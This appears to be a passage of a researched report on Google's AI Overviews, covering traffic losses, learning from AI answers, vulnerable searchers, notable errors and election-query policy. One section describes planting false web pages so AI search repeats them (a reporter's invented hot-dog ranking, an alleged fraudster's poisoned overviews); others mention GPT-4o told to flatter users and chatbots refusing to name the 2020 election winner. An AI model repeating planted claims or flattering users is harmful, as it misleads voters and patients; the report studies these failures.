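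The exploratory results for AI Mode were worse for both websites and users. Participants clicked 0.36 times per search and rated satisfaction, quality and ease at around three out of five. Those who disliked it most had probably left the study, so the true ratings may be lower. But Agarwal and Sen imposed AI Mode on every search, and people who choose it for some of their questions may like it much better.

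### The effect on Wikipedia

Publishers can't run an experiment on Google, but they can compare traffic before and after AI overviews launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, made this comparison for Wikipedia, which many overviews cite. Americans mostly read Wikipedia in English, so the American launch in May 2024 should have affected the English edition more than the German or French ones.

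Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan followed about half a million articles that existed in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. They counted only visits that came directly from search engines. In simplified form, their method works like this:

effect = (English visits after ÷ English visits before) ÷ (German visits after ÷ German visits before) − 1

Suppose English visits fell by 10% and German visits to the same articles fell by 5%. The effect would be 0.90 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or about −5%. Dividing by the German change removes anything that affected both editions, such as a news event or a general decline in searching.

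Visits from search engines to English Wikipedia fell by an estimated 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 15%, a figure that still circulates. That version compared English with the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions, and counted all page views instead of only visits from search engines.

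The estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Japanese with the newer data, it rose to 16.53%. They give this result less weight because the Japanese edition has a very different readership and the comparison covers fewer months. That is reasonable, but since the estimate can triple with the choice of language, the method is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

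The launch was also not random. English-speaking readers might have moved to ChatGPT faster than German-speaking ones in the same months, and the method would count that difference as an effect of overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much drift of this kind it would take to undo their result. The fall remained statistically clear if drift after the launch was up to 40% of the largest change seen before it in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one, so drift as large as that earlier change could have erased the finding.

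The smaller Wikipedia estimate is compatible with the 39.8% fall in clicks, which covers only searches with an overview. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, and most of their searches in 2024 brought up no overview. If 40% of its search visits came from Americans and overviews cut those by 19%, as in the field experiment, the total would fall by 7.6%. The 40% is an assumption, and the fall would be smaller still in 2024 because overviews were less common then than in 2026.

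The true loss could also be larger than the estimate, because people who arrive from Google often go on to read other articles, and those page views are lost too. The study did not examine whether fewer readers lead to fewer volunteers or worse articles.

### What people learn from AI answers

A voter who reads the correct deadline in an overview doesn't need to click. The lost visit hurts the website, but it harms the voter only if they end up knowing less. Several experiments have compared what people learn from AI with what they learn from searching the web, but most tested chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about overviews.

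The largest experiment on political knowledge is favourable to AI. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,147 people in Britain for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

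Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. On the researchers' scale, researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the chatbot group differed from the search group by only 0.02. The margin of error on that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, so a chatbot could still be about a third worse than search or about 50% better, but a collapse in political knowledge is very unlikely.

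People with a chatbot were also faster, averaging 17.9 minutes for both topics compared with 19.8 for those who searched. In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction changed what people believed any more than the standard version did. This is surprising, because the one-sided health summaries moved attitudes easily. The results may differ because participants here judged factual statements, whereas those in the health experiment gave opinions.

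Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which used two nationally representative American samples. Participants answered questions about crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google Search or without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users, and they understood the material somewhat better.

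The results show that getting an answer from AI doesn't necessarily leave people less informed. But the experiments covered national or global topics that had been reported on for years, and the models in the British trial could not search the web as an overview does. The finding may not hold for local voting rules, where AI answers are less reliable.

Seven experiments with 10,462 participants suggest that people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web links, even when both contain the same core facts (Melumad and Yun, 2025, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*). Melumad and Yun argue that finding the important points in separate pages and fitting them together is part of learning, and that a summary does this work for the reader.

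Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators judged it without knowing how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the evaluators found the advice from AI users less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice from web search users, and were less willing to follow it.

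Participants had little reason to try hard, though. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice, and that people with a personal stake might learn differently. A voter worried about losing a mail ballot may read an overview more carefully or open the links as well.

These results can all be true because the researchers measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones, while Melumad and Yun looked at how well people could explain a subject to someone else. Shallow knowledge is enough for a voter who only needs a registration deadline, but it is a bigger problem for someone deciding how to vote on a ballot measure with several consequences and an unfamiliar legal text.

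In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot built on the state's official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide, before and after the November 2024 election. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. Those who started with less information also found that learning took less effort.

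BallotBot had two advantages over a search overview. It used one official source, so its answers couldn't draw on outdated county pages or partisan websites, and voters could ask it to explain whatever they hadn't understood. Google could match the first advantage by restricting its sources for voting questions. The experiment also compared BallotBot's users with people reading a long official document, not people searching the web.

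## Whether less experienced searchers are more at risk

Critics expect AI overviews to do the most harm to people who have little practice in searching or judging sources. For that to be true, these people would have to see overviews more often than others, believe them more readily or check them less. Researchers seldom measure search skill directly. They record age, education, income or experience with AI instead, and none of these closely matches it. For example, a 20-year-old who has never voted may search well, while a retired teacher who knows the voting rules may struggle with a page of results.

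### Who sees overviews

Inexperienced searchers would see more overviews than experienced ones if they typed more full questions. In the audit of trending searches, full questions triggered overviews far more often than keywords did. Li and Aral found a similar pattern when only seven countries had the feature. They ran 11,372 queries from nine collections of searches, and overviews appeared for 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular website. The form of a query predicted an overview slightly better than its topic did, and the country made little difference.

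But software entered these queries too, so they can't show whether less experienced searchers type more questions. Those searchers may well do so, but people who use chatbots every day, many of them experienced searchers, may also have got into the habit of typing whole sentences.

The number of overviews a person sees also depends on how much they search. At the rates in the trending-search audit, in a week someone who asks Google ten questions would see about six overviews, and someone who enters 50 keyword searches would see about five.

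Surveys suggest that less experienced groups see fewer overviews, or at least notice fewer. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 American adults in August 2025. In it, 57% of college graduates said they saw AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 38% of people without a degree. Older people reported seeing far fewer than younger people did.

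These answers depend on people recognising an AI summary when they see one. In the same survey, 13% weren't sure how often they came across them, and someone who mistakes the summary for an ordinary part of the page might report seeing none. Browsing records avoid this problem. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* used the March 2025 browsing data of 900 adults and found that 58% had made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. It did not break that figure down by age or education. It found no major differences by age or education in who visited pages that mentioned AI, but those pages included shopping sites and news stories, so the result doesn't show who sees overviews.

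Data on other AI tools give another reason to suspect that the age gap is partly a difference in how often people notice overviews. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States and Britain. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 59% had used a generative AI tool in the past week, compared with 20% of people aged 55 and over. Most of that difference came from ChatGPT, which people have to seek out. Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI showed no real age gap, probably because their companies had put them inside products that people of all ages already used. Google does the same with overviews, so older people may get them nearly as often per search as younger people.

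People don't always read the overviews they get, though. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 60% of American adults say they read AI search summaries, 30% say they don't and 10% aren't sure. The share who say they read them falls from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026). The other survey questions about overviews show the same trend with age.

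| What people say | Youngest group | Oldest group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see AI summaries often or extremely often | 62% (under 30) | 23% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center, August 2025 |
| They ever read them | 72% (under 30) | 38% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| They find them extremely or very useful (of those who have seen one) | 25% (under 30) | 12% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center, August 2025 |
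| They always or often click the links (of those who saw one that week) | Nearly 40% (18 to 24) | 28% (55 and over) | Reuters Institute, summer 2025 |

First-time voters are mostly young, so they are probably among the keenest readers of overviews. People who assume that vulnerable searchers are elderly will overlook them.

### Who believes them

The groups that critics worry about tend to express more doubt about AI summaries. Pew Research Center found that, among people who had seen the summaries, 63% of those with high incomes had at least some trust in the information, compared with 50% of those with low incomes. Across all income groups, 53% had at least some trust, but only 6% had a lot. YouGov's *Should AI generated search summaries replace traditional search*, a poll of 1,167 American adults in February 2025, found more scepticism among older and rural people. In the Reuters Institute's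 survey of six countries, younger adults trusted AI search answers slightly more than older adults did.

General scepticism may not protect someone who needs a date and finds one at the top of the page. Experiments are a better guide because participants judge an actual answer. When Li and Aral showed people text from real overviews, those without a college degree trusted it less than graduates did and were less willing to share it, though Li and Aral describe only the sharing difference as statistically significant. People who worked in technology or often used generative AI trusted the text more than those who didn't.

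By contrast, adding links to an AI answer raised trust more among people without a degree than among graduates, and more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it. Li and Aral conclude that less educated people are more vulnerable to a "veneer of rigor".

Li and Aral found that links increased trust more among people without a degree than among graduates, but this doesn't show that people without a degree are more at risk. They started with less trust, so the larger increase may only have brought them level with graduates. Google's overviews normally come with links, so the relevant comparison is how much each group trusts answers with links, which can't be determined from the size of the increase alone. Li and Aral also combined valid and invalid links when they compared education groups, so the comparison doesn't show that less educated people were worse at spotting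 the invalid ones.

The paper contradicts itself on whether experience with AI matters. According to its results section, the effect of links did not depend significantly on how often people used generative AI, but according to its discussion, links had more effect on people with less experience. It is safer to rely on the results section. The sample also included few complete beginners, since 85% of participants had used generative AI before.

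Li and Aral found clearer signs of a difference when they showed some participants Google's explanation of how overviews work, which describes the technology's pros and cons and says that drawing on high-quality web results reduces errors. On average, the explanation had no effect. But after reading it, people who had never used generative AI trusted the answer more and were more willing to share it. People without a degree also became more willing to share it. The explanation may therefore reassure newcomers rather than help them judge an overview.

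Knowing little about a subject is another kind of inexperience. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the health topic, then compared the effects of one-sided summaries. Summaries that stressed benefits shifted attitudes by about 0.4 points on average, and the shift was about 0.2 points smaller for each extra point of familiarity. If the relationship is linear, someone one point less familiar than average would have shifted by nearly 0.6 points, and someone one point more familiar by less than 0.2. Familiarity reduced the effect on intentions by a similar amount.

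Summaries that stressed harms, by contrast, changed the attitudes of people who knew the topic about as much as those of people who didn't. If anything, they changed the intentions of well-informed people more, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Xu, Dash and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance but treated familiarity as an open question, and they tested many combinations, so some of these differences may not reappear in another sample.

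General trust in AI had a more consistent effect. People with more trust in AI shifted further toward the summary on several outcomes, whether it stressed benefits or harms. Graduates and frequent AI users were more trusting in Li and Aral's experiment. If the same holds for searchers in general, a slanted overview could sway some experienced people more than it sways beginners.

### Who checks them

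Agarwal and Sen have the best evidence on checking because they recorded what people clicked with and without overviews. They compared participants by age, gender, race, trust in AI and comfort with AI tools, and found the clearest differences by age and comfort. "Older" here means over 37, the median age in the study.

| Group | Extra clicks to outside websites, per affected search, when the overview was hidden |
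|---|---|
| Aged 37 or under | 0.18 |
| Over 37 | 0.32 |
| Less comfortable with AI tools | 0.15 |
| More comfortable with AI tools | 0.28 |

Overviews reduced clicking more among older participants, who made about 0.11 more clicks per search than younger ones when the extension hid the overview. With an overview on the page, the two age groups clicked at nearly the same rate. Overviews seem to have removed older people's extra habit of visiting websites, leaving them checking about as much as everyone else.

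People who were comfortable with AI tools clicked about as often as people who weren't when there was no overview, but made 0.14 fewer clicks per search when one appeared. Participants who trusted AI-generated information also made about 0.10 fewer clicks than the rest when an overview appeared. The people most at ease with AI therefore checked least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that beginners are less careful.

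This is still weak evidence. Agarwal and Sen planned the comparisons in advance, but they tested five traits, and neither the age difference nor the comfort difference would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons. They did not compare people by education. They also admitted only people who, in the previous 20 days, had visited Google at least ten times, opened at least 25 different websites and browsed on at least ten days. This excluded people who hardly use the web, the group the critics have in mind.

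In a Reuters Institute survey, however, 33% of people who had seen an AI search answer in the past week said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Of those who trusted the answers, 46% said they clicked regularly, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more rather than to check the answer, or that regular clickers may come to trust the answers because the sources match them.

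In Agarwal and Sen's records, by contrast, people who trusted AI clicked less. The studies may disagree partly because the survey asked about links in the AI answer, while the browser extension recorded visits from anywhere on the results page. People also misremember their habits or describe the ones they think they should have. Li and Aral found that participants with more trust in AI answers clicked more but spent less time on the page. A short visit is better than none, but it may not be long enough to notice that a county website gives a different deadline.

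Many people told the Reuters Institute that they look for a second source when the subject is health or politics. That habit would help voters, but the survey can't show whether the least experienced people share it. The institute used an online panel that people choose to join, and warns that such panels under-represent people with little formal education and those who are rarely online.

Figures on clicking from chatbots often appear in the same discussions, but they describe a different group of people. In Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. This gap is not proof that people don't check AI answers, because only about 10% of respondents used chatbots for news in a given week. GIJN reports that 42% of chatbot users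 clicked through regularly, which works out to about 4% of all respondents.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts. These users are unusually interested in news and chose to use a chatbot, so their habits are a poor guide to how someone looking up a polling place would treat an overview that appears in the results.

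### Answers in Spanish

Even expert searchers can get worse answers because of the language they use. In an audit of AI answers before the 2026 midterms, 32% of the Spanish answers to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones.

The combined figure doesn't show how many Spanish speakers would have been misled. A voter who gets a refusal or a blank knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may not. The figure also isn't specific to overviews. A missing overview does less harm than a chatbot's refusal because the ordinary links are still on the page, but those links are little help if they lead to official pages in English that the voter can't read.

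In the comparison with Baidu, Google showed overviews about as often for Chinese queries as for English ones. That test did not include Spanish, and the overviews could still differ in quality between languages.

### The case that overviews help these people most

Defenders can argue that the people critics want to protect, including slow readers, have the most to gain. A blind voter who uses a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, may prefer one short answer to listening to ten results. A person who speaks English as a second language may find a plain summary easier than a legal notice.

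Overviews also reach people who don't use other AI tools. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of Americans with high incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with low incomes. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% did. Some people who don't use chatbots said this was partly because they didn't know how. An overview requires no account and no new skill, so it could narrow the gap between people who get help from AI and people who don't.

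Many people who use chatbots for news want simpler text. The Reuters Institute found that 48% of such users aged 18 to 24 had asked a chatbot to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over, though both groups were small. In the 2026 survey, about a third of people who used chatbots for news did so to simplify it, and in Austria this was the most common use. GIJN mentions translation as another attraction.

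None of this shows that overviews help people with low literacy. Most chatbot users follow the news closely, and they can ask for a simpler version or a translation, whereas an overview gives everyone who sees it the same text unless they continue in AI Mode. BallotBot's results for less informed voters are more encouraging, but they come from a chatbot limited to one official guide. An easy answer can also omit what disabled voters need most, such as the caveats about access that chatbots left out in CDT's test.

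Whether an overview helps or harms these people depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 people who read with difficulty look up a registration deadline, and the overview gives five of them a wrong date. If 40 would otherwise have given up looking for the date on the county's website, the overview has probably helped the group. But if all 100 would have phoned the election office and got the right date, all the overview has done is add five mistakes.

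## What individual errors and planted answers reveal

Audits measure how often overviews go wrong. Individual incidents are more useful for learning how a bad answer came about, because someone has often traced the answer to its source page. In the best-documented cases, Google's system misread a source, relied on the only page it could find, followed the slant of a question or left out something the reader needed.

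A single incident proves that a failure can happen, but not how often. If overviews appeared worldwide at the rate measured among American desktop users, Google would show nearly six billion a day. Even if only one in a million was ridiculous, people could post almost 6,000 new examples every day. A steady supply of bad answers could therefore come from a very low error rate or a high one.

The examples that spread furthest are also unusual, because people share them for their absurdity. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison (2024) says he heard that AI companies talk privately about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing picture. Most people can tell that advice to eat rocks is wrong, but a voter registration deadline that is a week too late looks plausible. Hardly anyone would post that error, though it could do far more harm.

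### Misread sources

In the weeks after Google turned on AI Overviews for Americans in May 2024, people posted dozens of strange answers. One overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, an idea from a joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating rocks, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* independently confirmed that overviews were recommending one to three rocks a day. An Associated Press reporter received the false answer that astronauts had met cats on the Moon, according to Euronews' *Google's new AI summaries tool causes concern after producing misleading responses* (2024).

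The most serious political error was in an answer to Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who asked how many US presidents had been Muslim. The overview listed Barack Obama as one and cited a chapter by historians in an academic book. The chapter only discussed the false theory about Obama's religion. Anyone who glanced at the citation without opening it would probably have been reassured to see a scholarly source.

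Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, attributes the errors to misunderstood queries, misread language on web pages and a shortage of good information. Google says overviews don't generally invent things as other language models might, because it designed them to show only what top search results support. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2024), that even if Google had not made up the false information, it was still retrieving it and putting it into its summaries.

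Some widely shared screenshots of AI overviews were fake. Google says it never showed the ones about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence until someone else gets the same answer. But failing to reproduce the answer doesn't prove that the screenshot is fake, because Google may write a different overview the next time.

Google blocked the Obama answer immediately because it broke the company's content policies. It then made more than a dozen broader changes. Its systems got better at recognising nonsensical questions, used less satire and relied less on user-generated content where that could produce misleading advice. Google also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not helped, and tightened its rules for health queries.

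The Associated Press checked one answer before and after these changes. It had asked Google which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and Mary Catherine Aime, a mushroom specialist at Purdue University, found the reply mostly correct but potentially deadly. The reply told people to look for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many poisonous lookalikes also have. On 31 May, the same question produced a different overview that Aime still called "problematic". This one wrongly compared chanterelles to seashells or flowers. By contrast, a biologist who reviewed an overview about snake bites for the Associated Press called it "impressively thorough".

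Google has changed the model behind overviews several times since these answers appeared, but its systems still misread pages. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found that cited pages contradicted a small share of the claims in overviews. A fair test of progress needs new questions similar to those from 2024, because companies repair the answers that make news. Microsoft's Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reported that within a day of the complaints, Google had apparently fixed AI Mode's refusal to name the winner.

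### When one page decides the answer

The advice about rocks resulted from an unintentional data void as well as from satire. Google says practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any website discussed the question seriously. A company that makes geological software had republished the Onion article, and the overview drew on that page because there was almost nothing else to use.

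In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether someone could deliberately get AI tools to repeat a false claim. He published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. There had been almost no material on the topic beforehand. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that Google's data on searches for it was a flat line.

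Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. But he had also invented a list of traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping, and when his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during their conversation, an overview repeated the made-up names and achievements.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, wrote an article to try to take Germain's hot dog title, but failed. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage by then because several pages mentioned it, including the BBC article that explained it was false. If he is right, wider coverage makes an answer harder to replace, and even a correction can help a false claim persist. His explanation is only a guess about one failed attempt, and he could not remember whether Notopoulos had tested Google or ChatGPT.

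A similar weakness may have helped in a real fraud. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. Court documents state that search engines and AI tools sometimes confirmed he was a player because of his own false social media posts. He also appears to have shared screenshots of an overview that repeated the lie. If the allegations are true, these women did what digital literacy courses recommend and got false reassurance.

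Google changed its spam policies in May 2026 to also forbid "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*. Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Sites that break the rules can fall in the rankings or disappear from the results, Gizmodo reports. But Google can penalize a page only after noticing it, and a false claim published in the last week of a campaign may influence voters before then. The rules also don't cover honest mistakes or jokes.

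Little-known local candidates are probably more exposed to false claims in overviews than famous ones. Someone running for a school board may have a campaign website, a few social media posts and one mention in the local newspaper. If one of those pages contains a false claim, an overview could repeat it as fact to voters who know nothing else about the candidate. A false claim about a presidential candidate would appear alongside thousands of other pages about them.

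The risk may be smaller than the hot dog test implies, because candidates appear on official filing lists, local reporters cover some of them, and Google often shows only links for election questions. Fact-checks may also help. NPR mentions research by Wack and others in which language models gave much better answers once fact-checking articles were part of their training data. But few fact-checkers cover school boards. Researchers also can't easily measure the danger, because planting a falsehood about a real candidate could mislead voters.

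### Loaded wording

A person who half believes a rumour may search for it in the rumour's own terms. In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, the Australian researchers Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam tested how overviews respond to such searches. They collected first pages of Google results for a week in January 2026 and published their findings that September.

The searches covered two theories. The older one is that the "chemtrails" behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The newer one is that "15-minute cities", a planning idea in which people live close to what they need every day, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents. Kasianenko and colleagues compared general queries on each topic with queries that reflected these beliefs, taking examples from online forums and Google's data on popular searches. *Searching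 for the Truth*, a conference paper from an earlier stage of the project (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025), explains that longer queries matter because they are more likely to reveal what the searcher believes.

Overviews generally rejected the theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. The answers varied with the wording of the search, especially for less familiar claims. For example, "15 minute city segregation" carries a hint of suspicion that "15-minute cities" does not. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

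That percentage depends on some difficult judgements. Kasianenko and colleagues give the example of the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", for which the overview described critics' concerns about control as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Many people who reject the conspiracy theory also worry about surveillance in cities full of sensors, so other coders might have counted this answer differently. The researchers also chose queries likely to cause trouble, so 12.5% is not an estimate for conspiracy searches in general.

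Kasianenko and colleagues argue that people need facts and reasons, not just the word "misinformation". That seems sensible, but they studied what Google showed, not what readers believed afterwards. Ordinary search results had problems too, since the conspiratorial queries brought up links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

The earlier results on chemtrails were less favourable to Google. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) summarised a conference talk by Kasianenko, which reported that the overviews usually did not explicitly challenge the theory. Google may have improved the overviews before January, or the researchers may have used different queries or a different standard. Scientists do study ways of altering the climate, so a search for "fake clouds" could produce an overview of that research that doesn't mention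 the conspiracy theory.

The audit of pregnancy and baby-care questions found that wording doesn't always have a clear effect. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, Google's overview corrected the false premise. Loaded wording may matter most when few reliable pages address the claim directly, but nobody has tested that across subjects.

In response to the Australian study, Google said that overviews, like ordinary search, aim to match web content to the words in the query. The researchers want more protection against newer theories, and point out that Google demoted problematic chemtrails results after criticism in 2015. That may be why Google handled chemtrails, the older theory, better. It may also have helped that people have been writing rebuttals of the chemtrails theory since the 1990s, whereas a new election rumour would have none.

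### Missing context

On 2 January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of health overviews, for which its reporters ran medical searches and showed the results to charities and medical experts. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to Search Engine Journal's account of the investigation, *The Guardian*. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists said the overview's advice was the opposite of the standard advice. Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

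Those were plain errors, but the answers about liver tests failed less obviously. People who asked for the normal range got "masses of numbers" without any allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Guardian's follow-up report of 11 January, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). Even if every number was accurate and supported by the links, someone with liver disease could compare a result with those numbers, conclude that it was normal and put off a follow-up appointment.

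Google at first said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. By 11 January, it had removed the overviews for two searches about normal liver results. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate". That may be true of the liver numbers, but it doesn't address the complaint that patients could misunderstand them.

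Gizmodo repeated the two liver searches on 13 January and found short extracts from web pages in place of the overviews. An extract can also give a range without saying whom it applies to, so removing the overviews did not necessarily supply the missing context. The check also doesn't show whether other wordings of the question still produced overviews.

We can't estimate an error rate from the Guardian's examples, because its reporters were looking for problems. But their searches were much more ordinary than asking how many rocks to eat. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, analyzed 146 million results pages and found overviews on 44.1% of medical queries, more than double the rate for all queries, according to Search Engine Journal. Agnoli and colleagues found that omissions were still common when they tested health overviews in September 2026.

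## What search providers can change

Search providers can choose not to show overviews for election questions, which prevents the overviews from giving errors such as a wrong deadline. Google did this for the 2024 American election by extending to AI Overviews the restrictions it already placed on its Gemini chatbot. It explained that people rely on it for current facts about candidates, voting and results, and that "this new technology can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". The Decoder reported that Microsoft planned to send some election questions to ordinary search, and that neither Microsoft's Copilot nor Gemini would confirm that Joe Biden had won in 2020.

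### How often Google withholds overviews on politics

In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 7.5% of trending political queries in the United States, just over half the average for all subjects. The rate for health, also a sensitive subject, was 26.6%.

Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, collected more than 17,000 pages of Google results on politics and political news. Nearly half had an overview, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). In Switzerland, researchers ran more than 170,000 automated queries on Google and Bing during the campaign over a referendum proposal called "No to ten million". Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* reports that 43% of the Google queries produced an overview.

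| Source | Country | Searches | Share with an overview (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | United States, March and April 2026 | 2,166 trending queries on politics | 7.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | United States, March and April 2026 | 2,924 trending queries on law and government | 9.6% |
| Weinbrand | Australia, April to June 2025 | Political issues, elections, politicians and political news | Nearly half |
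| Swissinfo | Switzerland, during a referendum campaign | Queries about the referendum | 43% |

The choice of searches probably explains much of the gap. Weinbrand included long-running political issues, for which Google wrote fuller summaries than for political news. Trending queries follow the day's news, and many are probably just a politician's name. In the American data, two-word queries on any subject produced an overview only 3.4% of the time, so a list of names would have a low rate even if Google treated politics like everything else. Xu and colleagues may be right that the low rate is a sign of caution about politics, but to show it they would have to compare political and other queries of the same length and form.

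Google may apply different rules in different countries, and it changed how it handled questions about American elections in February 2026, between the Australian and American studies.

Even within one country, it can be hard to predict when an overview will appear. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated systems, tested Google before the September 2026 elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. In *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, Reuter (2026) reports that the group compared the results to roulette. Google did not reliably suppress overviews across the 4,480 election searches, and those it showed relied on a narrow set of sources, including a lot of YouTube, according to a summary by Renascence. In *KI und Demokratie*, AlgorithmWatch members Spielkamp and Helming (2026) object that some overviews offered a kind of voting advice.

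Withholding overviews helps most if it removes the worst ones. In the audit of pregnancy questions, the hidden overviews were irrelevant much more often than the visible ones, which suggests that Google's filter does some of this. Xu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across 19 subjects and found no clear relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them, but 19 subjects are too few to rule one out.

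Searchers seldom learn why an overview is missing. In Australia, Google sometimes displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", most often for political figures and sensitive topics. The ADM+S Centre points out that the message could mean Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or decided not to answer. In the American data, the same message appeared in the code of seven results pages but was hidden from searchers.

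### The switch to bare links

On or around 2 February 2026, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions while States United was testing it. Its responses had averaged 224.5 words in the last days of January. After the change, they were often just one sentence, "Here are top web results for exploring this topic", followed by links.

The share of responses that mentioned the state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero, because the new format had no explanatory text. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but voters no longer had guidance about which to open first. That guidance matters most to people who struggle with a page of results.

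Google made the change gradually, with summaries returning on some days, including 10 to 12 February, and then disappearing again. Spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries, so Google seems to have singled out elections, though a few checks aren't enough to confirm this.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search "more monetizable". States United treats the last as an admission by the company, but the reply is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a business decision without having any information about it.

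Nobody measured whether voters did better with the links. The summaries in this test contained no factual errors, so removing them prevented no known mistakes. But Google may have been guarding against errors too rare to show up in such a small test.

Withholding an overview also doesn't stop voters from getting an AI answer to the same question. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) tried a few election searches in June 2026 and found that Google's default search still left out AI content, while AI Mode and Gemini answered. By then, Google had announced that some queries would take people directly into an AI interface, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026).

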